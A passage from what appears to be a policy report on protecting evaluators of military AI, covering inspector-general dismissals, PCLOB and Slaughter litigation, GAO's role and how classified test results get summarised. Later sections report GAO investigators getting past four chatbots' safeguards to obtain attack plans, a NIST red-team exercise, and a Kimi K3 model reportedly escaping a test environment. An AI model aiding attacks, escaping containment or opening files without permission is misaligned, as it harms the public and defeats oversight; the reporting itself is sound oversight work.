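Before the dismissals, the Defense Department's inspector general's office had done some work on AI. A 2020 audit found that parts of the department and two contractors were not consistently protecting the data behind AI projects. A 2022 evaluation examined how the Maven team monitored its contracts. Neither measured how often a model was wrong. Inspectors general mostly employ auditors and investigators, and the office would need software testers to measure that.

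### The inspectors general's lawsuit

Storch and seven others sued on 12 February 2025 to get their jobs back. On 24 September, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, Law & Crime reports, but she did not reinstate anyone.

A court normally orders reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, which is harm that money cannot repair later. Reyes reasoned that if she reinstated the inspectors general, the president could give Congress proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. They had therefore lost at most 30 days in office. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes the passage in which she wrote that this loss was not irreparable. At an earlier hearing, she had pointed out that the president could also put them on leave for those 30 days.

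The judge postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided a related case. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Each plaintiff may eventually receive a few weeks' pay under the notice rule.

Her reasoning makes sense for the officials, but the rule also protected other people. An inspector general could use the 30 days to finish a draft, brief the committees and hand over evidence. If an evaluator had just found that a targeting model failed in snow, those 30 days could decide whether Congress ever heard about it. A lawsuit by dismissed officials is a poor way to make up for losing that time, because the loss falls mainly on Congress and the public.

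DOT&E's director has a weaker version of the same protection, with no notice period. After Reyes's ruling, a court seems unlikely to reinstate a director because the president gave inadequate reasons or none.

### PCLOB in the courts

On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered LeBlanc and Felten reinstated, ruling that Congress had clearly meant to protect PCLOB's members from dismissal at will. Six weeks later an appeals panel suspended his order while it considered the case.

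In that order, the D.C. Circuit (2025) relied on the text of the law. PCLOB's members are "principal officers", meaning they answer only to the president. The president can generally remove such officers at will unless a law uses very clear language to prevent it, and PCLOB's law contains no such language. Courts have occasionally inferred protection from removal for officials who decide cases as judges do, but PCLOB only analyses what agencies do and gives advice.

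The two men also argued that their removal left the board unable to do the work Congress had assigned it. The panel rejected this argument because the Supreme Court had recently suspended the reinstatement of officials at two other agencies despite the same argument. A quorum rule therefore does not protect members from dismissal, even when dismissing them stops the agency's main work.

The D.C. Circuit then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). A panel heard the case in November 2026, and its decision is pending.

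Both sides rely on the 2007 law that made the board independent. The 2004 law said that members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 Congress deleted that clause and moved the board out of the Executive Office of the President. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer cited these changes as evidence that Congress wanted the board to be independent of the president. The Justice Department finds it implausible that Congress would rewrite so much of the law and limit removal without saying so, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025).

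The members' reading fairly describes what Congress probably wanted. But the government has the simpler argument about the text Congress enacted, and the courts have been asking for explicit language.

### The constitutional argument for dismissal at will

The FTC's law did explicitly limit dismissals, allowing the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, because her service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of such commissions.

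According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority started from the sentence in the Constitution that gives "the executive power" to one president. It reasoned that everyone else in the executive branch who uses that power does so on the president's behalf. The president can answer for what they do only if he can remove those he does not trust, and voters can hold him responsible only if he can answer for them. The Constitution does not mention removal, but the majority held that executive power included the power to remove when the Constitution was written. It cited the debates of 1789, when the First Congress created the first three departments, and a 1926 decision about a postmaster.

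Some former inspectors general accept this view. Eric Soskin, who held the post at the Transportation Department, supported the government in Storch's case. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (Soskin, 2025) calls removal at will "the overwhelming default rule".

The argument is arguably strongest for weapons. The president commands the armed forces, and voters will blame him if soldiers die because a useful system arrived late. An unelected evaluator whom he could not dismiss would know some of the country's most valuable secrets and could influence whether soldiers received that system. If the evaluator were careless, biased or wrong, no elected official could do much about it. A 30-day notice rule would also leave someone the president distrusted in a secure room for another month.

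Justice Sonia Sotomayor disputed the history in her dissent, arguing that people at the founding held a wide range of views about removal and that more than a century of law and practice had relied on independent agencies. She called the decision "grievously wrong", according to TPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

Secret weapons raise a more specific objection. Voters can hold a president responsible for Maven's mistakes only if they know about them, and the evaluator may be the only person able to tell them. A president who can dismiss the evaluator before the report arrives controls the evidence voters would use to judge him. A defender of the majority's argument could reply that Congress can demand the information itself. This is a good reply if the information is kept where Congress can get it after the dismissal, which Congress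 can require by law.

### What Congress can still protect

National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) says that all that remains of *Humphrey's Executor* is the possibility that Congress may still be able to protect members of an agency from removal if the agency "exercises no part of the executive power". The Court did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency uses it when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court. In October 2026 the Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, which left in place a ruling that Congress could not protect her from removal.

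The table shows where this leaves the kinds of official who might evaluate military AI.

| Official | Protection in law | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a board that regulates companies | Dismissal only for cause | Unconstitutional for the FTC, and probably for most similar boards |
| PCLOB member | None written down | Appeal pending; an earlier panel favoured the president |
| Member of a future advisory board on military AI | Dismissal only for cause, if Congress writes it | Undecided |
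| Inspector general | 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | The president broke the rule, and a court did not reinstate anyone |
| Career employee | Dismissal only under civil service rules | A district court enforced the rules; the government plans to appeal |
| Head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Removal only by Congress | Not at issue in these cases |

A military AI board that only tested systems and gave advice would have a better claim to protection than the FTC, but that claim is far from safe. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts's examples of offices without executive power were courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary agencies. The D.C. Circuit has also described PCLOB, which only advises, as a part of the executive branch that the president must be able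 to supervise.

Every power Congress added would weaken the claim further. A veto over weapons would almost certainly count as executive power. The power to subpoena a vendor might count too, because the board would be using the law against a private company. Contracts that require vendors to cooperate would be safer.

The testers may be easier to protect from dismissal than the people who lead them. On 26 October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whose father, the former FBI director James Comey, is a critic of the president. The government argued that the Constitution let the president dismiss her without following civil service law. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that Furman rejected this as an attempt to "upend" settled law on lower-ranking officials.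 *Slaughter* left the question open, so a higher court could still disagree.

If Furman's ruling survives, an evaluation office could have a director whom the president can replace and career engineers whom he can't easily dismiss for an unwelcome result. Congress could let the engineers sign their own test reports and require a director who disagreed to attach a separate note instead of changing the text. But civil service rules protect a person from unfair dismissal much better than they protect an office from losing most of its positions, as DOT&E did in 2025.

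### The Secretary's power to stop an inquiry

The Defense Department's inspector general also has a weakness that predates the dismissals. In most agencies, the head may not stop an inspector general's audit or investigation. Section 408 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code makes an exception for the Defense Department. If an inquiry requires information about sensitive operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence, certain criminal investigations or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security, the inspector general works under the Secretary's direction. The Secretary can forbid the inspector general to start or finish the inquiry if he decides national security requires it.

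A thorough audit of Maven would fall under this exception because, unlike an audit of the department's travel expenses, it would need both operational plans and intelligence.

The exception has a reasonable basis. If auditors copied target lists during a war, an enemy would have another place to steal them from, and a badly timed inquiry could distract the people planning a strike. But the Secretary who decides whether an inquiry is too dangerous has also ordered the department to deploy new AI models within 30 days, so he would be judging an inquiry into his own policy.

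As a safeguard, the law requires the inspector general to tell the relevant congressional committees within 30 days when the Secretary stops an inquiry, and the Secretary to give them reasons within another 30 days. This should discourage casual use of the power. But it relies on an inspector general who is willing to send an unwelcome report, and the president can now dismiss that person with few consequences. An acting successor would have the same duty to report, but would know that the previous inspector general had been dismissed.

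The Secretary can also influence inspectors general by means short of removal. In a letter to Hegseth, House Oversight Democrats cite a department memorandum of 30 September 2025 on the speed, transparency and fairness of administrative investigations. Such investigations usually concern people's conduct, so the memorandum probably has little direct effect on audits of software.

Congress could narrow section 408 without abolishing it. It could make stop orders expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed them, and require that they reach the defence committees the same day instead of up to a month later. For systems already in use, it could let the Secretary postpone an inquiry but not prohibit it, since the department can choose a quieter time for the audit but can't undo strikes that relied on a faulty model.

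### Automatic reports to Congress

If the president can dismiss the evaluator at will, it may be most useful to protect the findings. The evaluator could deposit test results, logs and drafts with the defence committees every month, so that Congress would lose at most a month of work after a dismissal.

The deposits would have to happen on a schedule, because evaluators might be unable to reach their files after a dismissal. The inspectors general lost access to their offices and networks almost at once. A career records officer or the test software could send the files to the committees, which already have secure rooms and cleared staff.

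This design fits *Slaughter* fairly well because it does not force the president to keep anyone in office. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules of procedure that Congress sets for agencies. A president could still claim that some material was privileged or too sensitive to send, and disputes over this could take years. The department could also technically comply by sending 40,000 pages of logs with no explanation, so the law should require a short summary with the number of trials, the failures and the conditions.

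Quorum rules need care for the same reason. The Congressional Research Service lists them among the tools Congress still has, because the Senate can stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm its members. That restrains an agency that writes rules for companies, but an administration with something to hide would be happy if an evaluator could not act. This is another reason to let a military AI board publish its findings without a quorum.

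### An evaluator that belongs to Congress

The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. GAO is the obvious place for an independent evaluator of military AI, because it works for Congress and only Congress can remove its head.

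This protection limits GAO's powers, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. GAO could test Maven and publish its findings, but it could not approve the system or order the department to switch it off. That limit is acceptable for an evaluator, since under most proposals it would only inform the people who decide.

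Access is a harder problem. GAO can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. That exception could cover much of what Maven processes. Like a board modelled on PCLOB, GAO would also need an explicit right to run its own tests, and the staff and equipment to run them.

The president also nominates the head of GAO. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The last permanent head, Gene Dodaro, finished his term in December 2025.

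Being in the legislative branch does not guarantee protection either. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, but Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration has asked the D.C. Circuit to let it remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, while her case continues. GAO is in a stronger position because the Copyright Office's duties towards the public look more like executive work than GAO's audits do. A ruling for the president would still make it riskier to put a new testing body in the legislative branch if that body did more than test and report.

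### Outside contracts and parallel evaluators

Contracts avoid the constitutional question because an engineer at a nonprofit research centre is not a government officer, so *Slaughter* does not let the president dismiss that person. But the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, and Hegseth gave officials seven days to end DOT&E's contractor support. A contract offers more protection if someone outside the department holds the money and the right to cancel. For example, GAO could hire a research centre to run the tests and provide several years' funding in advance, though the department could still refuse to let the centre's staff in.

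With several evaluators, one dismissal doesn't end the testing, but the benefit depends on how many of them the same person can remove. If each of three evaluators had a 30 percent chance of losing its leaders, money or access during a presidential term, and these risks were independent, the chance of losing all three would be about 3 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

In January 2025, one White House decision removed about 17 inspectors general in a day, so their risks of removal were not separate. Suppose instead that a single decision has a 20 percent chance of disabling every evaluator in the executive branch, and that smaller, separate risks make up the rest of each evaluator's 30 percent risk of failure. Three executive branch evaluators would then all fail about 20 percent of the time. If one of the three belonged to Congress and its 30 percent risk was separate from the others', the figure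 would fall to about 6 percent.

These probabilities are invented, but the comparison holds for a wide range of numbers. The two strong links in a warhead have the same problem, because a single fire could defeat both. A third evaluator inside the Defense Department would add much less protection than a second one outside the executive branch.

Using parallel evaluators would expose the secrets to more people, and the department would complain about duplication, as it did when it cut DOT&E. But the evaluators don't all have to be large. DOT&E could run the full tests, the inspector general could check whether the department acted on the results, and GAO could repeat a small random sample of the tests. If the scores DOT&E gave a model suddenly improved after a change of director, but GAO's did not, Congress would know which tests to ask about.

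## Publishing a summary of a classified evaluation

Automatic reports to Congress could preserve an evaluator's findings after a dismissal, but the public would see them only if someone wrote an unclassified summary and officials agreed to release it. In the United States, those officials work for the executive branch, and the programme that the evaluators tested often has some influence over the decision. The White House can also stop reports that contain no classified information, as it did with CAISI's in June 2026.

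### How a secret finding becomes public

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the rules for classified information. Under a rule called portion marking, authors must mark every paragraph of a classified report with its level, such as U for unclassified or S for Secret. Evaluators mark their own reports, but they follow a guide that lists which facts about a system are classified. The programme office usually drafts this guide and a senior official approves it, so before evaluators have any findings, the office has already influenced what they can publish.

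If one paragraph includes both a system's test failure and the weather in which it failed, the whole paragraph is Secret. Evaluators who want to publish a finding should therefore put it in a separate paragraph from the sensitive details.

Security reviewers then check the unclassified paragraphs and consult the organisations whose information they contain. Evaluators and reviewers often negotiate over wording. A reviewer might replace "failed in 30 percent of cases" with "performance varied with environmental conditions", which is true but nearly useless to readers. Negotiation can also add information, as when PCLOB persuaded intelligence agencies to declassify facts about Section 702.

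An agency can choose not to release a document even if it is unclassified. A White House spokesperson defended this in a dispute over AI testing rules, saying that just because things were unclassified, officials would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

| Step | Who decides | Where an appeal lies |
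|---|---|---|
| Portion marking | The evaluator, following the classification guide | A formal challenge inside the agency, then an interagency panel |
| Classification review | Security reviewers, after consulting the owners of the information | The same |
| Wording | The evaluator and the reviewers, by negotiation | Usually only the agency's leaders |
| Release | The agency's leaders or the White House | None for the evaluator; outsiders can request the document and sue |

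The order forbids officials to classify information in order to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Anyone with authorised access to the information who thinks an official has done this can challenge the decision. If the agency rejects the challenge, the challenger can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from departments such as State, Defense and Justice. An agency head who loses there can ask the president to overrule the panel, so the whole appeal stays inside the executive branch.

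Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue to get them. But the act exempts properly classified information, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) restated in a case brought by a privacy group. The Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency* (2026) describes a dispute over a two-page list of any security clearances granted to Elon Musk. In March 2026 the judge let the government omit more of the second page than her October ruling had allowed. Courts examine claims that information is exempt, but settling a few lines can take months. FOIA also covers only existing records, so a judge can't use it to order an agency to write a summary.

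### Three summaries of the same failure

Suppose a cleared team tests a targeting aid that labels vehicles as military or civilian. The standard allows wrong labels in at most 5 percent of cases. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition | Trials | Wrong labels | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 1,200 | 12 | 1% |
| Night | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Blowing dust | 200 | 60 | 30% |
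| Total | 2,000 | 84 | 4.2% |

The aid passes overall and fails badly in dust. The department could publish any of these summaries.

| Summary | What the public learns | What an adversary learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent testers evaluated the aid in realistic conditions." | A test took place | Almost nothing |
| "The aid met its accuracy standard." | The aid passed, with no hint of the problem in dust | The aid usually works |
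| "The aid mislabelled 1 percent of vehicles in clear daylight, 2 percent at night and 30 percent in blowing dust." | Where the aid is unsafe, and what to ask the department about | When to move its vehicles |

The pass-or-fail summary is probably the worst for the public, even though it is more detailed than the bare statement that a test took place. Someone who reads that the aid passed may stop asking, whereas someone who reads only that it was tested knows that the result is missing. The pass also depends on the mix of conditions in the trials. If 40 percent of real images were dusty, 20 percent came from night flights and the rest from clear days, the failure rate would be 12.8 percent, more than twice the limit.

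A better summary would be: "The aid met its standard in two of three conditions and missed it by a wide margin in the third. Commanders may not use it in that condition until developers fix the fault." The public would learn that the fault exists and what the department has done about it. An adversary would also learn that the aid has a weakness, which is a real drawback, and could guess that the third condition is dust. But a guess would be less useful than confirmation, particularly to an army that can't see the aid's labels and would have to risk its own vehicles to check.

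The department could also consider the two kinds of mistake separately when deciding what to publish. Suppose 100 of the vehicles in the dust trials were military and 100 were civilian, and the aid missed 45 of the military vehicles and marked 15 of the civilian ones as military. The 45 percent figure would be useful to an enemy who wants to hide, but the department could publish the 15 percent figure, which matters more to civilians, as the result in the aid's worst condition without naming the condition. An enemy might still exploit that figure by driving close to civilian traffic, so reviewers would have to consider that risk too.

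Once developers had fixed the fault and replaced every old copy of the software, there would be much less reason to withhold the full table. A summary could include a date for reconsidering whether to publish the missing figures.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

Until June 2026, CAISI published some of its evaluations of commercial AI models, including a 1 May report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. By 11 May, however, the Commerce Department had removed the page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit models for testing, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

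On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order of 2 June. The sources also said that White House officials had ordered the May announcement removed. CAISI continued to test models and share results inside the government. Hindustan Times carries the Journal's article under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

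The reported reason was security, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the concern as possible misuse of models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Criminals could learn which model to use from a report that one is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks. Pausing while agencies decided which results to classify would also make sense, since they can't take back a published report.

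But this explains a short pause better than a long one, and it doesn't explain why CAISI couldn't publish less sensitive findings. According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the instruction as part of a struggle over who would control testing. They thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Asked about this, a White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together. Her answer did not address why the reports had to stop.

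Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role in testing and agreed that foreign governments might steal American technology or poison its data. But he argued that outside researchers learn from published evaluations, and that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. On this view, publication also helps national security.

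Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for a specific justification, by 1 September, for blocking the assessments, removing the information on the testing agreements and ousting two directors. He also objected that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to publish such results "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion.

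Khanna's letter also shows that the halt was partial. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, a partnership with CAISI, followed in October. Neither was CAISI's own full assessment of a leading American model.

On 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. The instruction to stop publishing was meant to last while agencies implemented the executive order. The order's 60-day deadline for the testing process passed on 1 August, so either implementation has run well past it or the reason for the halt has changed, and officials have not said which.

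### The refusal to release the testing framework

The administration has also refused to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that companies left out of an August briefing might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. At the briefing, officials said they planned a public event to promote it.

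Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the framework under FOIA on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, Kratsios's office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group argues that the executive is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). This argument may overstate the government's power, since the framework is officially voluntary, but readers would need to see the document to find out.

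The order proposed in Protect Democracy (2026) would have required the agencies to search for the records by 15 September and to release those not exempt under FOIA by 30 September, with an index explaining what they had withheld.

The first records arrived quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from Kratsios's office, almost entirely redacted. The pages revealed little more than the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects, including the framework's text and legal basis.

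On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office, answering for all four defendants, refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an unsigned article on a small news site, lists what the government withheld:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft executive order, which the government cited as its record on legal authority;
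- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could have early access to a covered model.

The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential customer lists, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. It said it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. No court seems to have ruled on the refusal yet.

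The case for keeping a list of trusted partners secret is easier to accept than the case for withholding every sentence of the framework. Hackers could use the list to choose which companies to attack for early access to a powerful model, and it could reveal a developer's customers. For the framework, officials could at least follow De Mooy's suggestion and publish which capabilities trigger a review.

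### What readers can judge when details are missing

GAO published a much fuller account of alarming results on 18 November 2026. It had covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Investigators posed as ordinary users and asked two of the chatbots, chosen at random, for help planning a bomb attack meant to kill many people, and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the investigators got past the safeguards of all four and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

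GAO withheld the prompts, the methods for getting past the safeguards, and the instructions for the attacks. It also did not say which chatbot produced which results. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's information technology audits, said in an agency video that the omissions were for safety. He told Cybernews, for its article *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, that there had been a "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the research at all.

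Readers can still judge GAO's main claim fairly well. The 61-page report explains how investigators checked the plans with experts and site visits, and it includes the companies' replies. It also lists mistakes in the plans. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* mentions roads in the wrong places and high walls that would have hidden a target. Listing the mistakes makes the report more credible, because an account written only to frighten people would probably have left them out.

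A single success shows that someone can get past a chatbot's safeguards, but four tests are too few to establish how often attempts succeed. If each test independently had a chance *p* of success, all four would succeed with probability *p*⁴, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.47. A true success rate of only 47 percent would therefore be consistent with the results. GAO's tests were also not a random sample, and GAO agreed that they were too few for statistical significance and could not support a ranking of the chatbots.

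Anthropic asked whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO thought a controlled comparison would be useful but had not tried to measure any gain in speed. OpenAI complained that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators'. Both objections are reasonable, but releasing the dangerous instructions would not have answered Anthropic's, because GAO had not compared the chatbots with internet search.

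Withholding the prompts also made the results harder for companies to use. In a letter quoted by Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and improve its safeguards. The remedy is to give each company its own results privately. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model and reported more refusals, but nobody outside the company has verified this.

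GAO could use the chatbots without permission because they were sold to the public, and the White House could not order it to stop publishing because it works for Congress. But for a classified system such as Maven, GAO would need the Defense Department's cooperation to get access and would have to submit its draft for a security review.

UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI is a useful comparison because it came from the kind of institute that might test military AI. Khanna quotes its finding that the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". This shows that the model would try to help an attacker, but it does not include the number of attempts or successes. A reader could reject the claim that the safeguards were strong, but could not estimate how dangerous the model was.

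In August a researcher reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Other researchers can check this finding because Moonshot released the model's weights. Nobody without a clearance can repeat a test of Maven, so a summary of a classified evaluation needs to include more about the method than a summary of a test on a public model. Outsiders also can't check the accuracy scores for the classifier that Anthropic built with the nuclear weapons agency, because the test questions are secret.

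### Slanted selection and combined secrets

Officials can mislead people without writing anything false if they choose which evaluations to publish. Suppose the department tests 20 systems, 12 pass, and it publishes summaries of only those 12. Readers would see only passes, although the real pass rate was 60 percent. A similar bias could arise if officials readily published the faults of Chinese models and kept those of American models secret. The Kimi K3 assessment fits that pattern, but it is only one case and doesn't show that officials have such a policy.

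The problem predates the present administration. In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems at a conference in Virginia, in an exercise run by NIST with Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST completed a report on the exercise but never published it. Sources told Wired that the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former employee said it had been "very difficult" to publish such studies under President Biden too.

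A public register would make this kind of selection visible. The department would list every evaluation it started, under a code number if necessary, and state whether it finished the work and published a summary. Readers who saw 12 summaries for 20 evaluations would at least know that eight were missing. If a sudden rise in the count might reveal a secret programme, the department could delay the entries or publish totals once a year.

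The other objection is that harmless facts can combine to reveal a secret. The department gave this reason for restricting DOT&E's old annual reports, and the classification order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new.

This can happen through subtraction. In the invented example, suppose one document reports that the targeting aid gave 84 wrong labels in 2,000 trials overall, and a later one reports 24 wrong labels in 1,800 trials in clear weather, by day and night. Anyone who has both can work out that the aid got 60 of the remaining 200 trials wrong. If the department then advertises for a contractor to collect images of dust storms, an enemy can guess that the aid often fails in them.

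The objection is sound, but it could apply to almost any fact, since almost any fact could reveal a secret when combined with some other fact. Reviewers who raise it should have to identify the secret and the documents that would together reveal it, in a classified note if necessary. In this example, they could prevent the exact subtraction without withholding the whole summary, by rounding the overall result to "below 5 percent" and leaving out the number of trials in each condition.

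### Templates, deadlines and the evaluator's objection

It is easier to agree on a summary before anyone knows the result. Afterwards, a programme office with a bad score has a strong reason to find the details sensitive, and an evaluator who wants attention has a reason to include too many. The two sides could instead agree on a template before testing and have security reviewers clear its headings and permitted answers in advance. For the invented targeting aid, the completed form might look like this:

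- Permitted use: labels vehicles for an analyst, who checks each label.
- Testers: a cleared team that the programme office did not choose or pay.
- Access: the version in service, its logs and its operators.
- Trials: about 2,000, in three conditions.
- Result: met the 5 percent standard in two conditions and failed in one.
- Action: commanders may not use the aid in the failed condition.
- Evaluator's view: this summary is a fair account of the results.

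The template would have prevented the misleading pass because it requires a result for each condition. But a programme office could get around this by insisting on a single condition called "all weather", in which the aid passes at 4.2 percent. The evaluator should therefore choose the conditions, and the reviewers should decide only whether the form may name them. The template also needs space to report failures that nobody predicted, such as an agent opening files without permission.

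A deadline for publishing a summary helps only if missing it has consequences. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for an answer to its request, which was refused on 30 October. Its lawsuit made the government account for the records it was withholding, but not release them. The department's own model schedule suggests a limit of about 30 days for a summary, because a later summary may describe a version of the system that soldiers no longer use.

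If reviewers missed the deadline, the department would have to publish the completed template unless the Defense Secretary or deputy secretary signed an objection and sent the reasons to the defence committees. A Secretary could object every time, but the register would show a long list of personal refusals. The president might also argue that Congress can't order the release of national security information against his wishes. That argument would be weaker here because his own officials would already have cleared the template's headings and permitted answers.

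Of all the lines in the template, the evaluator's view of whether the summary is fair discloses the least. It reveals no figures or conditions, but it makes it much harder for officials to publish a technically true summary that leaves out the main result. If the department had published only "The aid met its accuracy standard", the evaluator could have marked the summary as unfair. An adversary would learn that something was wrong, but not what. The line should be compulsory, so that leaving it blank also warns readers. An evaluator who could lose a clearance or a contract for giving an unwelcome answer may still sign an unfair summary, so this remedy depends on protecting the evaluator's job and access.

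Congress should receive the full version when the public receives the summary. Cleared committee staff could then compare the two, and the committee could publish a sentence on whether it agreed with the evaluator. Budd and Khanna could only ask for CAISI's findings, whereas members could enforce a legal duty to deliver reports. Members who read the full version still could not discuss its secrets freely. The Senate's rules let its intelligence committee ask the full Senate to vote on releasing classified information over the president's objection. That is too drastic for a routine dispute over wording, but the committee could use it if a department hid a fault that was killing civilians.
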